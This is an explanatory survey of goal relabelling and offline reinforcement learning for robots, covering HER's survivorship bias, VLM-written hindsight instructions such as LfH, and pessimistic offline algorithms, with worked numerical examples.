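HER replaces a missed goal with one that the attempt reached, so the relabelled records never show a missed goal. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls the result survivorship bias. If chance can keep a robot from reaching a goal, HER substitutes that goal only in attempts where the robot happened to reach it.

Suppose a robot can get a cup onto a tray by tossing it, which works 10% of the time, or by placing it, which works 50% of the time. The robot has tossed the cup 10 times when the tray was the goal and 990 times when it was pursuing other goals. It has placed the cup 100 times, always with the tray as the goal. Each time the cup lands on the tray, HER adds four copies of the attempt, relabelled with the tray as the goal. When the cup lands elsewhere, HER labels the copies with that place instead, so they add nothing to the records about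 the tray.

| | A: toss | B: place |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of reaching the tray | 10% | 50% |
| Tries with the tray as the goal | 10 | 100 |
| Tries with another goal | 990 | 0 |
| Arrivals on the tray | 100 | 50 |
| Stored successes for "tray" | 1 + 400 = 401 | 50 + 200 = 250 |
| Stored failures for "tray" | 9 | 50 |
| Estimated chance | 98% | 83% |

A robot that relies on these estimates will toss the cup. Both estimates are too high, but tossing wrongly ranks above placing because most of the tosses happened under other goals, where 891 misses were left out of the records about the tray. If the robot had tossed the cup only the 10 times when the tray was the goal, the estimate for tossing would be 5 successes in 14 records, or 36%, which is still too high but lower than the estimate for placing.

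The robot in this example pursues the right outcome but is wrong about how to reach it reliably. Its misses were the only evidence that tossing is unreliable, and relabelling turned them into evidence about something else.

*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proves that the bias disappears if the same action in the same state always has the same result and every goal is reachable from every starting state. To show how bad it can get otherwise, Blier and Ollivier gave the agent in a simple navigation problem an extra action that sends it to a random place and freezes it there for the rest of the attempt. HER recorded the jump as a good way of getting to wherever the agent landed, so the agent learned to choose the jump every time.

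The proof covers many simulated robots, including the 2017 arm, but gives less assurance about physical ones. A gripper that closes on a cup in what looks like the same way may hold it or drop it, depending on friction and small position errors that the robot can't observe. In the records, the effects of these look like chance.

### Correcting for luck

Schramm and colleagues calculate how far relabelling distorts the records. Let s be the state, a the action, s′ the next state and g′ the substitute goal. Among the relabelled records, the next state appears with probability

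P(s′ | s, a, g′) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g′ | s′) / P(g′ | s, a),

where P(g′ | ·) is the probability that HER will select g′ as the substitute. For a toss that reaches the tray, this is 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1, so in the relabelled records a toss always works.

Reweighting those records can't repair this by itself, because they contain no misses to give more weight to. USHER, the method that the paper proposes, therefore also relabels some transitions with goals drawn at random, whether or not the attempt reached them. If these make up a share α of the relabelled records, each record gets the weight

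W = P(g′ | s, a) / [α P(g′ | s, a) + (1 − α) P(g′ | s′)].

With α = ½, 55% of the records of tosses for the tray are arrivals and 45% are misses. Each arrival gets a weight of 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, and each miss gets a weight of 2. The weighted share of arrivals is 0.55 × 0.18, which brings the estimate back to 10%.

In practice, another network has to learn the probabilities. The method needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER, and its proof assumes that the observed state contains everything that affects what happens next.

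The paper compares HER and USHER on tasks where chance affects the outcome. In a small grid world, the robot trained with HER took a short path on which it had a 75% chance of getting stuck, while the one trained with USHER took a longer, safe path. A simulated car learned to run a red light when trained with HER and to wait when trained with USHER. A simulated robot that had to throw a ball in occasional wind succeeded 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER, averaged over five training runs. On robot-arm tasks with no randomness, the two methods performed equally well.

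Another test used a physical wheeled robot and a short route that was sometimes blocked. In simulation, the policy trained with HER drove into the obstacle repeatedly and succeeded about half the time. The policy trained with USHER hit it once, went around, and succeeded nearly every time. On the real robot, USHER succeeded six times out of ten and HER four, a difference too small to be much evidence. The robot was also replaying action sequences recorded in simulation, so it couldn't respond to what happened during the run.

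An earlier proposal, *ARCHER* (2018), gives relabelled records numerically greater rewards than real ones. *Cluster-based Sampling in Hindsight Experience Replay for Robotic Tasks (Student Abstract)* (2022) describes this as two multipliers, one for each kind of reward, with both equal to 1 in ordinary HER. *ARCHER* reports faster learning than HER across several tasks, although HER sometimes caught up later, and it includes no test on a real robot. Even if the speed-up is real, the multipliers would not help with the cup or restore the missing failures. Under rewards of 0 and −1, every relabelled arrival on the tray has a reward of 0, which stays 0 when multiplied.

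Blier and Ollivier avoid choosing substitute goals by outcome. Their algorithm, δ-DQN, credits each visited state to the goal it satisfies and uses independently drawn goals for the rest of the calculation. This removes the bias but makes the estimates much noisier. δ-DQN learned to move an arm's tip to a point but failed at pushing a box, where HER succeeded. HER may well be the better choice for a largely predictable task, despite its bias.

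Another kind of error can look similar but arises even in a deterministic environment. In *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) speed up learning by adding up relabelled rewards over several steps. They then have to correct for the error this introduces, because an older policy chose those steps.

### Imitating relabelled attempts

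Some methods don't use value estimates. They label each attempt with the outcome it reached and train the policy to copy the recorded actions when given that outcome as a goal. This is simple and often works well, but *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) proves that it can make a policy worse.

They show that the procedure amounts to two operations. It first averages the robot's behaviour over all the goals it was pursuing, and then reweights each action by how well it leads to the goal in question:

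new π(a | s, g) ∝ Q(s, a, g) × β(a | s),

where β is the averaged policy and Q measures how likely action a is to lead to g. The reweighting always improves on the average. But the average itself may be much worse than what the robot was already doing for that goal.

Suppose a robot sorts boxes into a near bin and a far bin, and is asked for each equally often. Placing a box gets it into the near bin 80% of the time. Tossing it gets it there 40% of the time, and is the only way to reach the far bin. At first the robot places 90% of boxes when asked for the near bin and tosses 90% when asked for the far one, so it succeeds on 76% of near-bin requests.

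Averaged over both requests, the robot places half of the boxes and tosses half. Reweighting these by 80% and 40% gives a new near-bin policy that places two-thirds of the boxes, and success drops to 67%. If the robot collects new attempts with its new policies and repeats the procedure, success falls to 60%, then 56%, and on toward 40%, because the robot keeps learning to toss from attempts at the far bin that landed in the near one.

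More data or a larger network would not help, because the calculation already assumes perfect learning. Eysenbach and colleagues propose learning the averaged policy separately and dividing it out, so that the reweighting applies to what the robot was doing for that particular goal. In the example, this raises near-bin success from 76% to 78%.

How much the corrected method helps depends on how skewed the data are. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, it improved the median result by a negligible 3%. When the researchers changed the tasks so that some actions were much more common than others, the improvement was 149%. With skewed goals, it was 62%. They suggest that existing benchmarks may be accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform. A robot in use is likely to have skewed data, since people ask for some things far more often than others.

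They also found that treating some outcomes as failures for every goal, instead of counting every attempt as a success at something, made results worse when data were scarce and better when data were plentiful. Relabelling every attempt gives more examples to learn from but adds some bias, a trade-off that is more worthwhile early in training than late.

If only one outcome matters, the robot can avoid the averaging problem by making every attempt with that goal and imitating only the ones that succeed. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) reports that this practice is widespread, including in robotics, where a success detector selects the attempts to imitate. Without relabelling, however, the robot does not learn from its failures as it would with HER.

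### Relabelling as a guess about intent

The previous methods pick a substitute by looking at where an attempt ended. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, treat the choice as inverse reinforcement learning: given an attempt, for which task would it have been a good one? Their answer is a probability for each task ψ in a given set,

q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) exp( Σₜ r_ψ(sₜ, aₜ) − log Z(ψ) ),

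where p(ψ) is how common the task is, the sum is the reward that attempt τ would have earned in it, and log Z(ψ) reflects how much reward the task offers.

The last term stops the method from assigning every attempt to an easy task. Suppose an attempt would earn 8 points in an easy task with log Z = 12 and 5 points in a hard task with log Z = 6, and both tasks are equally common. By points alone, the easy task would get a probability of 95%. Subtracting log Z changes the scores to −4 and −1, so the hard task gets 95% instead, because the attempt was mediocre for the easy task but nearly as good as possible for the hard one.

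HER is the special case in which the reward is 0 if the attempt ends at the goal and minus infinity otherwise, so only the goal that matches the final state has any probability. According to the paper, this reward is "rarely the metric of success that we actually care about". The general formula also covers tasks such as walking with a certain mix of speed and posture, where no final position defines success.

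In simulated experiments on six goal-reaching problems, agents that used this formula for relabelling learned at least as fast as agents that used the alternatives. Relabelling with the final state did worse than relabelling at random on some of the problems. On two problems with extremely rare rewards, only the agents that used the formula made progress.

The paper describes the procedure as inferring the agent's intentions, which can be misleading. An expert demonstrating a task has an intention to infer, but when a beginner robot fumbles, the formula still returns a task that would make the fumble look competent. The method chooses this task from a set whose rewards someone has already specified. It is a better way of deciding what an attempt can teach, but the formula does not include the person's actual request, so, like HER, the method does not establish what the person wanted.

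### Goals that no single state defines

Matthews and colleagues state that HER assumes that each goal has a yes-or-no reward and that a function maps every state to the one goal it achieves. The second assumption fails for everyday requests such as "wash up the dishes", because many different states of a kitchen count as having clean dishes, and each of them also satisfies other goals.

They used Craftax to build a test with such goals. In this game, the agent explores a new world each time, gathers materials and makes tools. The full version of the test has 512 goals, from standing next to a tree to making a diamond pickaxe. Adding HER to a standard algorithm improved its results only marginally on the full version, but helped more on a simpler version with 136 goals.

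The researchers instead trained a single network to estimate every goal at once, so they no longer had to choose substitute goals. Each transition updates all the estimates. This ran 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, whereas relabelling each transition 512 times would have been 264 times slower than the new method. The all-goals network did well on hard goals but was often worse than the standard methods on easy ones, so the researchers used it to teach a second network that concentrates on the commanded goal. That combination gave the best results.

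When a robot learns about every goal from each attempt, the failures also stay in the data. A walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist can serve as a successful example of reaching the dentist and a failed example of reaching the office. In the cup example, all 1,000 tosses would count toward the estimate for the tray, 100 as successes and 900 as failures, so the estimate would be 10% without any reweighting. However, the designers have to supply a working test for every goal on the list. In Craftax, a program can check each goal from the agent's observation.

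Other recent work keeps the map and tries to make better use of it. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *GCHR* that copying relabelled attempts offers no guidance in situations from which no attempt has reached the goal. They also encourage actions that the policy would take for other goals the robot has visited, since these may be steps along the way. The argument assumes that a robot can get from any state satisfying a goal to any other state satisfying it. This is plausible for an arm that can hold its hand in one place with its elbow in different positions. The assumption fails if the goal is a full cup's position on the tray and the robot has tipped the cup over there. The map returns the same goal for the upright cup and the spilled one, but the robot can't get from the spilled cup back to the full one.

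## Can relabelled failures teach a robot what an instruction means?

When the goal is a position, HER can take a substitute goal directly from a recorded state. But people usually give robots instructions in words, and no simple rule turns a camera image into an instruction that the robot has carried out. If the arm puts the blue cup on the tray, it has satisfied "put the blue cup on the tray", "put a cup on the tray" and "pick up something blue". Whoever relabels the attempt has to work out from the video what happened and then choose a description. That choice determines which words the robot will connect with its movements.

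### Putting a failed attempt into words

In *HIGhER*, Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019) had an agent learn the missing map from scenes to sentences. The agent moved around a small grid world and fetched objects on request, such as a tiny light blue ball. Each success paired a final scene with an instruction that correctly described it, and a second network learned from these pairs to describe the final scenes of failures. The agent began using these descriptions after 1,000 successes, when only about 18% of the descriptions were right. It still ended up nearly as good as an agent whose failures were labelled perfectly by a program. However, a robot that never succeeds could not collect those first 1,000 pairs.

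In *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022), Röder, Eppe and Wermter applied the idea to a simulated arm that had to touch one of two objects. In the hardest version, with nine colours and three shapes, the arm succeeded about 40% of the time without relabelling, 65% with a learned labeller, and only 30% with a program that always gave the correct label. They suggest that relabelling works well when the robot misreads the instruction but competently does what it thinks was asked. If it understood "green" but clumsily bumped into the blue block, relabelling presents the clumsy movement as the way to reach something blue. Errors by the learned labeller may have reduced this effect, but that explanation is speculative.

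Later systems used vision-language models (VLMs), which already connect images with words. *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduced DIAL. People described 2,800 of 80,000 human demonstrations, and a VLM trained on those descriptions labelled the rest. Success on 60 new instructions rose from 42.5% to 60%. The accuracy of the labels mattered. When the VLM gave every demonstration ten labels, of which 57% were accurate, success was 35%, worse than with no relabelling. All of DIAL's recordings showed people steering the robot competently, so the VLM did not have to label failures.

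SOAR, which Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024) describe in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, learned from the robots' own attempts. An image model turned each instruction into a picture of the next step, and the policy learned only to reach the scene in the picture. Training replaced some of those pictures with images of scenes the robot had reached during the attempt, as in hindsight experience replay (HER). Average success over ten scenes rose from 28% to 57%. The parts that handled language stayed frozen, so practice improved the robot's movements but could not change how it interpreted the instructions. A comparison policy that received the words directly improved less. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a vision-language model (VLM) wrongly marks a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success, a policy that receives the words directly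 learns the failed movement as the meaning of "open the drawer".

### When eight failures teach nothing

Xu and colleagues let a VLM relabel failures while the policy is still practising. Their method, Learning from Hindsight (LfH), builds on *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). In GRPO, the robot makes a group of attempts at the same instruction, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the others:

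Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ).

Here Rᵢ is the score of attempt i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and Aᵢ is the attempt's advantage. Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, whether the arm dropped the cup or delivered the wrong one.

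If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) calls such a group "degenerate", because it has no effect on the policy. At a 5% success rate, all eight attempts fail in 0.95⁸, or 66%, of groups. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for the same average success rate, this share is larger if some tasks are harder than others. For example, if the robot never succeeds at half of its tasks and succeeds 10% of the time at the rest, 72% of groups contain only failures.

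These groups are useless because GRPO only compares attempts with one another. Nie and colleagues instead gave every success +1 and every failure −1 when training a language model on school mathematics. With groups of four, accuracy reached 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for a standard version of GRPO. The same scores could be used to train a robot, but an all-failure group would only discourage what the robot had just done, without indicating what to do instead, whereas LfH searches the group for something to encourage.

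### How LfH relabels a group

LfH relabels any group whose average score is below 0.8. It picks one failed attempt at random and sends the video to a VLM, along with the original instruction and a list of objects in the scene. The VLM first checks whether the gripper touched anything. If it did not, the VLM answers "Nothing", and LfH does not use the attempt for relabelling. Otherwise, the VLM writes a short instruction for what the robot did, such as "put the tape in the bowl".

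In a second query, LfH asks the VLM whether each attempt in the group completed the new instruction, and scores yes as 1, no as 0 and unsure as 0.5. The attempts must share one new instruction because GRPO could not meaningfully compare them otherwise. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) describes a similar combination for navigation robots, in which a model writes an instruction for the whole path and a separate step verifies it.

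In the cup example, suppose a person asks the arm eight times to put the red cup on the tray. The arm puts the blue cup there three times, drops a cup four times and does nothing once. The table shows what happens if LfH picks one of the blue-cup attempts and relabels the group.

| What the arm did | Attempts | Advantage under "red cup on the tray" | Advantage under "blue cup on the tray" |
|---|---|---|---|
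| Put the blue cup on the tray | 3 | 0 | +1.29 |
| Dropped a cup | 4 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |

The policy now learns to deliver the blue cup when someone asks for it. The relabelled group does not directly discourage taking the blue cup when someone asks for the red one. That discouragement has to come from how the network generalises, or from a later group in which at least one attempt delivers the red cup and the others score worse by comparison.

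The robot made these attempts while following a different instruction, so learning from them requires a statistical correction. For each action, the exact correction takes the ratio of its probability under the new instruction g′ to its probability under the old one g, then multiplies these ratios over the current step and all earlier ones. Over hundreds of steps the product becomes unusable. A ratio of 0.94 at each of 400 steps, for instance, gives about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. In Xu and colleagues' data the median product was 1.9 × 10⁻¹², and about a sixth of the products were too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

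LfH therefore uses only the ratio for the current step,

r = π(a | o, g′) / π_old(a | o, g),

where o is what the robot observes and π_old is the policy that made the attempt. Its median was 0.94, so a typical action was almost as likely under the new instruction. This makes training stable but introduces a bias, because it ignores how the robot reached that situation. An arm that knocked the blue cup into its own gripper while reaching for the red one may be in a position it would rarely reach when asked for blue. LfH treats that position as if the new instruction had led there. The bias is small when both instructions call for similar movements. Two versions of the full correction did worse than GRPO without any relabelling, so accepting the bias seems reasonable.

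The final objective adds the relabelled groups to ordinary GRPO and caps their contribution so that a few bad labels can't dominate an update. The robot still receives the original success reward throughout training.

### Five times fewer attempts

Xu and colleagues first tried LfH on a simulated kitchen task, "close the microwave". The starting policy never succeeded at it, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from and its success rate stayed at zero. LfH relabelled the failed attempts with what the arm had done instead, such as opening the door or placing a mug inside, which made nearly 80% of the groups of attempts usable for training. LfH reached 60% success by training step 60.

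The main comparison uses LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of the LIBERO tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) built it because VLAs that scored above 90% on LIBERO seemed to be repeating memorised movements. In one demonstration, a model was told to pick up the salad dressing. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was replaced with random letters, and it grasped at the air when the bottle was gone. The LfH experiments use a version of LIBERO-PRO that keeps familiar scenes but asks for a different object, action or final state.

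Averaged over four sets of ten tasks and four training runs, GRPO stopped improving after about 30 training steps, and LfH reached the same level in 6. At 64 attempts per step, which three of the four sets used, that is 384 attempts instead of about 1,920. LfH also beat GRPO when GRPO used Robometer, a reward model that gives partial credit for progress on the original instruction. LfH improved two other VLAs, GR00T and OpenVLA-OFT.

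The fivefold saving comes from a comparison that measures improvement relative to each task's starting success rate, so going from 2% to 6% counts as much as going from 20% to 60%. A robot can therefore improve a lot by this measure and still fail most of the time. In the set called Goal, success after 20 steps was 29.1% with LfH and 22.8% with GRPO.

A physical Franka arm had to put a green container in a bowl. The robot had seen demonstrations with both objects, but never of putting one into the other, and its initial success rate was 0%. It often grasped a roll of tape regardless of the instruction. After 160 attempts, with a person judging success, LfH reached 56% and GRPO 22%. The gap is large, but each method had only one training run, so some of it could be luck.

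Three controls help explain the improvement in simulation. One replaced the new instruction with a paraphrase of the original and kept the original scores, to test whether more varied wording was enough. Another kept the original instruction but had the VLM rescore the attempts. The third assigned random scores, so that the groups no longer had zero advantages. All three did only slightly better than GRPO and much worse than LfH. Training longer on the same attempts did not close the gap with LfH. The policy benefited from a new instruction together with scores that matched it.

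### Why a policy can ignore its instruction

The Franka arm kept taking the tape, which is a common kind of failure. When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 new tasks in familiar scenes, it carried out the old task in 60.9% of attempts. A policy can learn to do this because in many datasets the picture alone is enough to predict the right action.

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a quantity from information theory, I(a; ℓ | o), to describe the problem. It measures how much the instruction ℓ reveals about the action a once the robot has seen the scene o. If every recording from a scene shows the arm taking the red cup, the instruction adds 0 bits, and a policy can ignore it without making any errors in training. If half of the recordings show the arm taking the red cup and half the blue one, each with the correct instruction, it adds 1 bit about which cup to take. With a 90 to 10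 split, it adds 0.47 bits, so using the words still helps the policy, but less than with an even split.

Relabelling does not guarantee an even split, because it only describes what the robot did. Glossop and colleagues had a VLM write instructions for existing recordings of robots driving, then trained a policy on them. The policy learned to navigate well but largely ignored language, because most recordings showed similar, generic driving. They then added *counterfactual labels*, which describe something the robot could have done from the same place but didn't. If the robot had turned right toward a hallway, the VLM might propose going left to a door. A simpler policy that reliably follows commands such as "turn left" supplied the matching actions.

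Adding these examples roughly doubled the success rate of a real wheeled robot in tests with 27 instructions, and that of a robot arm when the table held distracting objects. Without distractors, the arm performed similarly with and without the added examples, presumably because the scene alone showed which task was intended. The labels still pushed the policy to use the instruction, even though human judges rated only about 60% of the descriptions of real behaviour and 70% of the counterfactual ones as correct.

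How well a robot follows instructions depends on the model as well as on the variety of its training data. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (Kuramshin, Aslan et al., 2026) likewise attributes poor instruction following to a lack of variety and uses a VLM to split demonstrations into smaller, separately labelled tasks. But in *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues found that models trained on the same data can differ greatly. They trained VLAs on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. Some models followed the angle instead of the instruction, while a small model called SmolVLA never did. When the researchers replaced the VLM inside SmolVLA, it followed the angle too.

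The proposed remedy, *task scrubbing*, adds a classifier that predicts the task from the visual features, while training adjusts those features to make the prediction harder. The instruction then becomes the more reliable clue to the task. In simulation and on real robots, this often eliminated the reliance on visual cues.

### Shuffling the instructions

LfH can supply some of the missing variety, because the same kitchen now appears with "put the mug inside the microwave" and "pull the microwave door open", each paired with different movements. Xu and colleagues tested whether this pairing mattered by shuffling the new instructions among the relabelled groups, so that a group in which the arm had moved the mug might be labelled with the instruction to open the door. The recordings, scores and advantages stayed the same. Success at closing the microwave fell from 94% to 0%, no better than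 GRPO without relabelling.

This is good evidence that the policy used the words. If it had ignored its instruction, it would have learned the same thing from both versions of the training data. The relabelled attempts therefore did more than give the arm practice at handling mugs and doors.

The result tells us less about whether the policy learned what the words mean. It might have learned that "open" and "close" describe opposite changes to a door, as Xu and colleagues hypothesise. Or it might have simply linked each whole sentence to a particular routine, and shuffling would have disrupted that too. Testing the trained policy on new combinations of the same words, such as instructions to close a drawer or put the mug in a bowl, could distinguish between these explanations.

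Under the instruction "close the microwave", the share of attempts directed at the mug fell to 0% as success rose from 0% to 94%, even though LfH had been rewarding the robot for moving the mug under a different instruction. A policy that ignored the words would have gone for the mug more often whatever the request. Evidently, the robot could learn what to do with the mug and still leave it alone when asked to close the door.

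The original reward also influenced this behaviour. Once a few attempts had closed the door, it gave them a positive advantage and every attempt that went for the mug a negative one. Relabelling probably helped the policy reach its first successes, and ordinary GRPO could then have done much to separate the two tasks. LfH also stops relabelling groups that average 0.8 or more, so near the end of training the policy was practising almost nothing except closing the microwave. Someone would have to ask for the mug again to check whether the policy still connected "mug" with the mug.

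Relabelling may also have strengthened the effect of word meanings the policy had already learned. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5, the model with which most of the LfH experiments began, can locate a named object after it has moved. This ability already guides the arm, but a remembered location often overrides it. When they stopped the instruction from affecting the actions through the image, correct reaches fell from 29 in 200 attempts to none. They then strengthened the instruction's influence through the image and removed its influence by other routes. Without further training, the arm reached the moved object in 52.6% of attempts instead of 22.0%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Relabelled failures could produce a similar change by making the instruction useful during training. That would be just as welcome to the person giving the instruction, but the meaning of the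 words would have come from the VLM's earlier training on images and text.

Some of the benefit may come from general practice at grasping and moving objects rather than from learning language. In a preliminary test, LfH also helped when the instructions stayed the same and only the objects' positions changed.

If relabelling teaches words in a reusable way, it should also help on other tasks. Xu and colleagues tested policies trained on one LIBERO-PRO set on eight instructions from another, with unfamiliar scenes. LfH did better than GRPO on five, equally well on two and worse on one. If the two methods were equally good, LfH would still win at least five of the six untied instructions about 11% of the time. The result is encouraging, but eight instructions are too few to settle the question.

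The VLM can also label attempts wrongly. In one example, it described an attempt with a wine bottle as pouring the contents into a bowl, which apparently never happened. Cideron and colleagues found that random errors do surprisingly little harm. Their agent reached 80% of its best performance even when each word for an object's attributes had a 50% chance of being wrong. The wrong words varied, so the correct word was still the most common. But a VLM that consistently mistakes one object for another would teach the robot the wrong name. The second query may not catch the mistake, because the same VLM answers it. The "Nothing" and "unsure" answers help with unclear videos, and removing either one reduced LfH's gains, but they can't help when the VLM gives a definite answer that is wrong.

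Finally, LfH, like HER, depends on the robot failing in different ways. If the Franka arm had taken the tape in every attempt, the instruction would again have added 0 bits. Xu and colleagues could vary how much the attempts differed by changing the amount of random noise in the robot's actions. Too little noise made the attempts too similar, and too much made them incoherent. LfH gained more than GRPO from an intermediate level, where the arm made varied mistakes that a VLM could still recognise as attempts at something.

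## What does offline reinforcement learning take from a log of poor attempts?

Offline reinforcement learning usually keeps a failed attempt's goal and score and looks for parts worth repeating, whereas relabelling gets some use out of the attempt by changing its goal. Offline reinforcement learning needs only a fixed log, so engineers can apply it to recordings they already have.

### Joining parts of different rollouts

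Suppose a log holds 200 attempts to put the red cup on the tray. In the first 100, the arm gripped the cup around the body and then tossed it. The grip held 90% of the time, and 20% of the tosses worked, for 18 successes. In the other 100, the arm gripped the rim and then lowered the cup. That grip held only 30% of the time, but lowering worked for 90% of the cups it held, for 27 successes.

A policy that imitates the whole log succeeds about 23% of the time, like the log itself. Imitating only the successful attempts raises this to 33%, because the policy still mixes both grips and both ways of letting go. Offline reinforcement learning instead estimates the value of each action, assuming that the robot acts as well as it can afterwards:

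Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next situation and a′ an action available there. Ignoring the discount, lowering a held cup is worth 0.9 and tossing it 0.2, so holding the cup is worth 0.9. Gripping the body is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and gripping the rim 0.27. The resulting policy grips the body, lowers the cup and succeeds 81% of the time, although no attempt in the log combined the two. Researchers call this *stitching*.

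In 72 attempts, the arm held the cup by the body, then tossed it and missed. These attempts all scored 0, but they provide most of the evidence that this grip is reliable. The calculation assumes that a held cup is equally easy to lower whichever way the arm grips it. It also needs some attempts in which the cup ended up on the tray, since otherwise every value would be 0.

### Why untried actions get low values

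A robot trained offline can't test its value estimates for untried actions, which is why *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls offline training harder than learning by practice. The formula makes the problem worse because it takes the maximum estimate, which is likely to be too high. Suppose ten untried actions would each work 30% of the time, and the network's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.61. A practising robot could correct that estimate by trying the action, but in offline training the error remains, and the formula passes it back to every earlier step that leads there.

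Pessimism prevents this by lowering the value of actions that the log covers poorly. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) analyses an algorithm that subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty shrinks as n, the number of examples of the action in the log, grows. A simple version is β/√n. With β = 0.5, an action that worked in 60 of 100 tries gets a value of 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55. One that worked in its only try gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the algorithm ranks the well-tested action higher. An action with no examples gets the lowest possible value.

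Other algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) describes one of them, implicit Q-learning (IQL), as a way to exploit poor robot data. IQL estimates how well the better recorded actions turn out, then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage. It never has to evaluate an action outside the log.

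### When it beats imitation

Kumar and colleagues compare limits on how far each method can fall short of the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, these are

imitation: (C − 1)H + |S|H/N,
offline reinforcement learning: √(C|S|H/N) + C|S|H/N.

Here N is the size of the log, |S| is the number of possible situations, and H is roughly the length of the task. C measures how poorly the log covers what the best policy would do. It equals 1 if the log comes from that policy and grows as coverage gets worse. More data shrinks every term except the first term for imitation, because a policy that copies poor behaviour perfectly is still poor. If C is exactly 1, offline reinforcement learning has no general advantage over imitation.

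Offline reinforcement learning can regain its advantage over imitation even with near-expert data if only a few moments of the task are critical. An arm can approach a cup in many ways and must be precise only when it closes the gripper. Offline reinforcement learning can use the reward to learn that many approaches are good enough, whereas imitation tries to reproduce each recorded one. It also has an advantage on long tasks if the log includes some mistakes and still covers the best policy's path.

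Kumar and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to open a drawer and grasp an object. In two cases, the arm had to clear the way first. They used conservative Q-learning (CQL), a common pessimistic algorithm. One log came from a scripted expert, and another of the same size came from a noisy version of the script and included failed attempts.

| Task | Imitation, expert log | CQL, expert log | CQL after tuning, expert log | CQL, noisy log |
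|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move object, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Replacing expert attempts with a mixture that included failures raised success on the last task from 23.5% to 85.7%. The mixture shows what happens after a small error, which flawless attempts don't. Without tuning, however, CQL was no better than imitation on two of the three tasks. Tuning it required expertise but no new attempts.

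Results on physical robots have been less favourable. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) found that every algorithm it tested performed poorly on logs from policies at different stages of training, the kind a practising robot would produce. The algorithms relied on a consistent expert to imitate, and they generally fell further short of that expert on hardware than in simulation. In *Identifying Expert Behavior in Offline Training Datasets Improves Behavioral Cloning* (2023), plain imitation beat the offline reinforcement learning algorithms on expert data for robotic manipulation. For mixed logs, the researchers therefore tried to imitate only the expert attempts. Rewards alone were not always enough to identify these attempts, because in a lifting task the expert and the weaker policy earned similar totals.

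Stitching can also help without a full reinforcement learning algorithm. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (2025) searches imperfect demonstrations for situations that resemble expert ones, then traces backwards to extract the movements that led to them. In one recording, the robot reached for a teapot correctly but failed to position it above the cup, so only the reach was useful. The paper reports improvements of more than 23% on real-robot tasks, with 20 trials per setup.

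*Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies offline reinforcement learning to tabletop tasks in simulation and to furniture assembly on a real robot. The reward is 1 for data from good demonstrations and 0 for everything else, including play and failed policy rollouts, so nobody has to write a reward for the task. Someone instead specifies the goal by choosing which recordings count as good, and the reward contains no description of assembled furniture.

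### Training on zero, random and reversed rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested how much the reward matters by replacing it. They set every reward to zero in one version of each log, replaced each reward with a random number between 0 and 1 in a second, and reversed the sign of each true reward in a third. They then ran ordinary offline algorithms on these logs and scored the resulting policies by the true reward.

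The experiments covered about 16,000 agents trained in simulation with five algorithms. Two of these, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. Two others, IQL and CQL, were popular in practice. The fifth, the decision transformer, predicts the next action from a requested total reward and has no setting for pessimism. In an earlier paper, Shin, Dragan and Brown had noticed that some agents learned well from zero or random rewards, but had not fully explained why.

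### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid world. An agent has 20 steps to reach a key. It earns +1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other move, and once at the key it can stay there. The log contains 500 attempts, of which 100 follow the best route to the key and 400 run into the lava. Recording stopped whenever the agent touched lava.

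An agent trained by imitation copied the most common route, walked into the lava and scored −1.19. An agent trained with PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm, reached the key and scored 0.92, the best possible result, whether it was trained with the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

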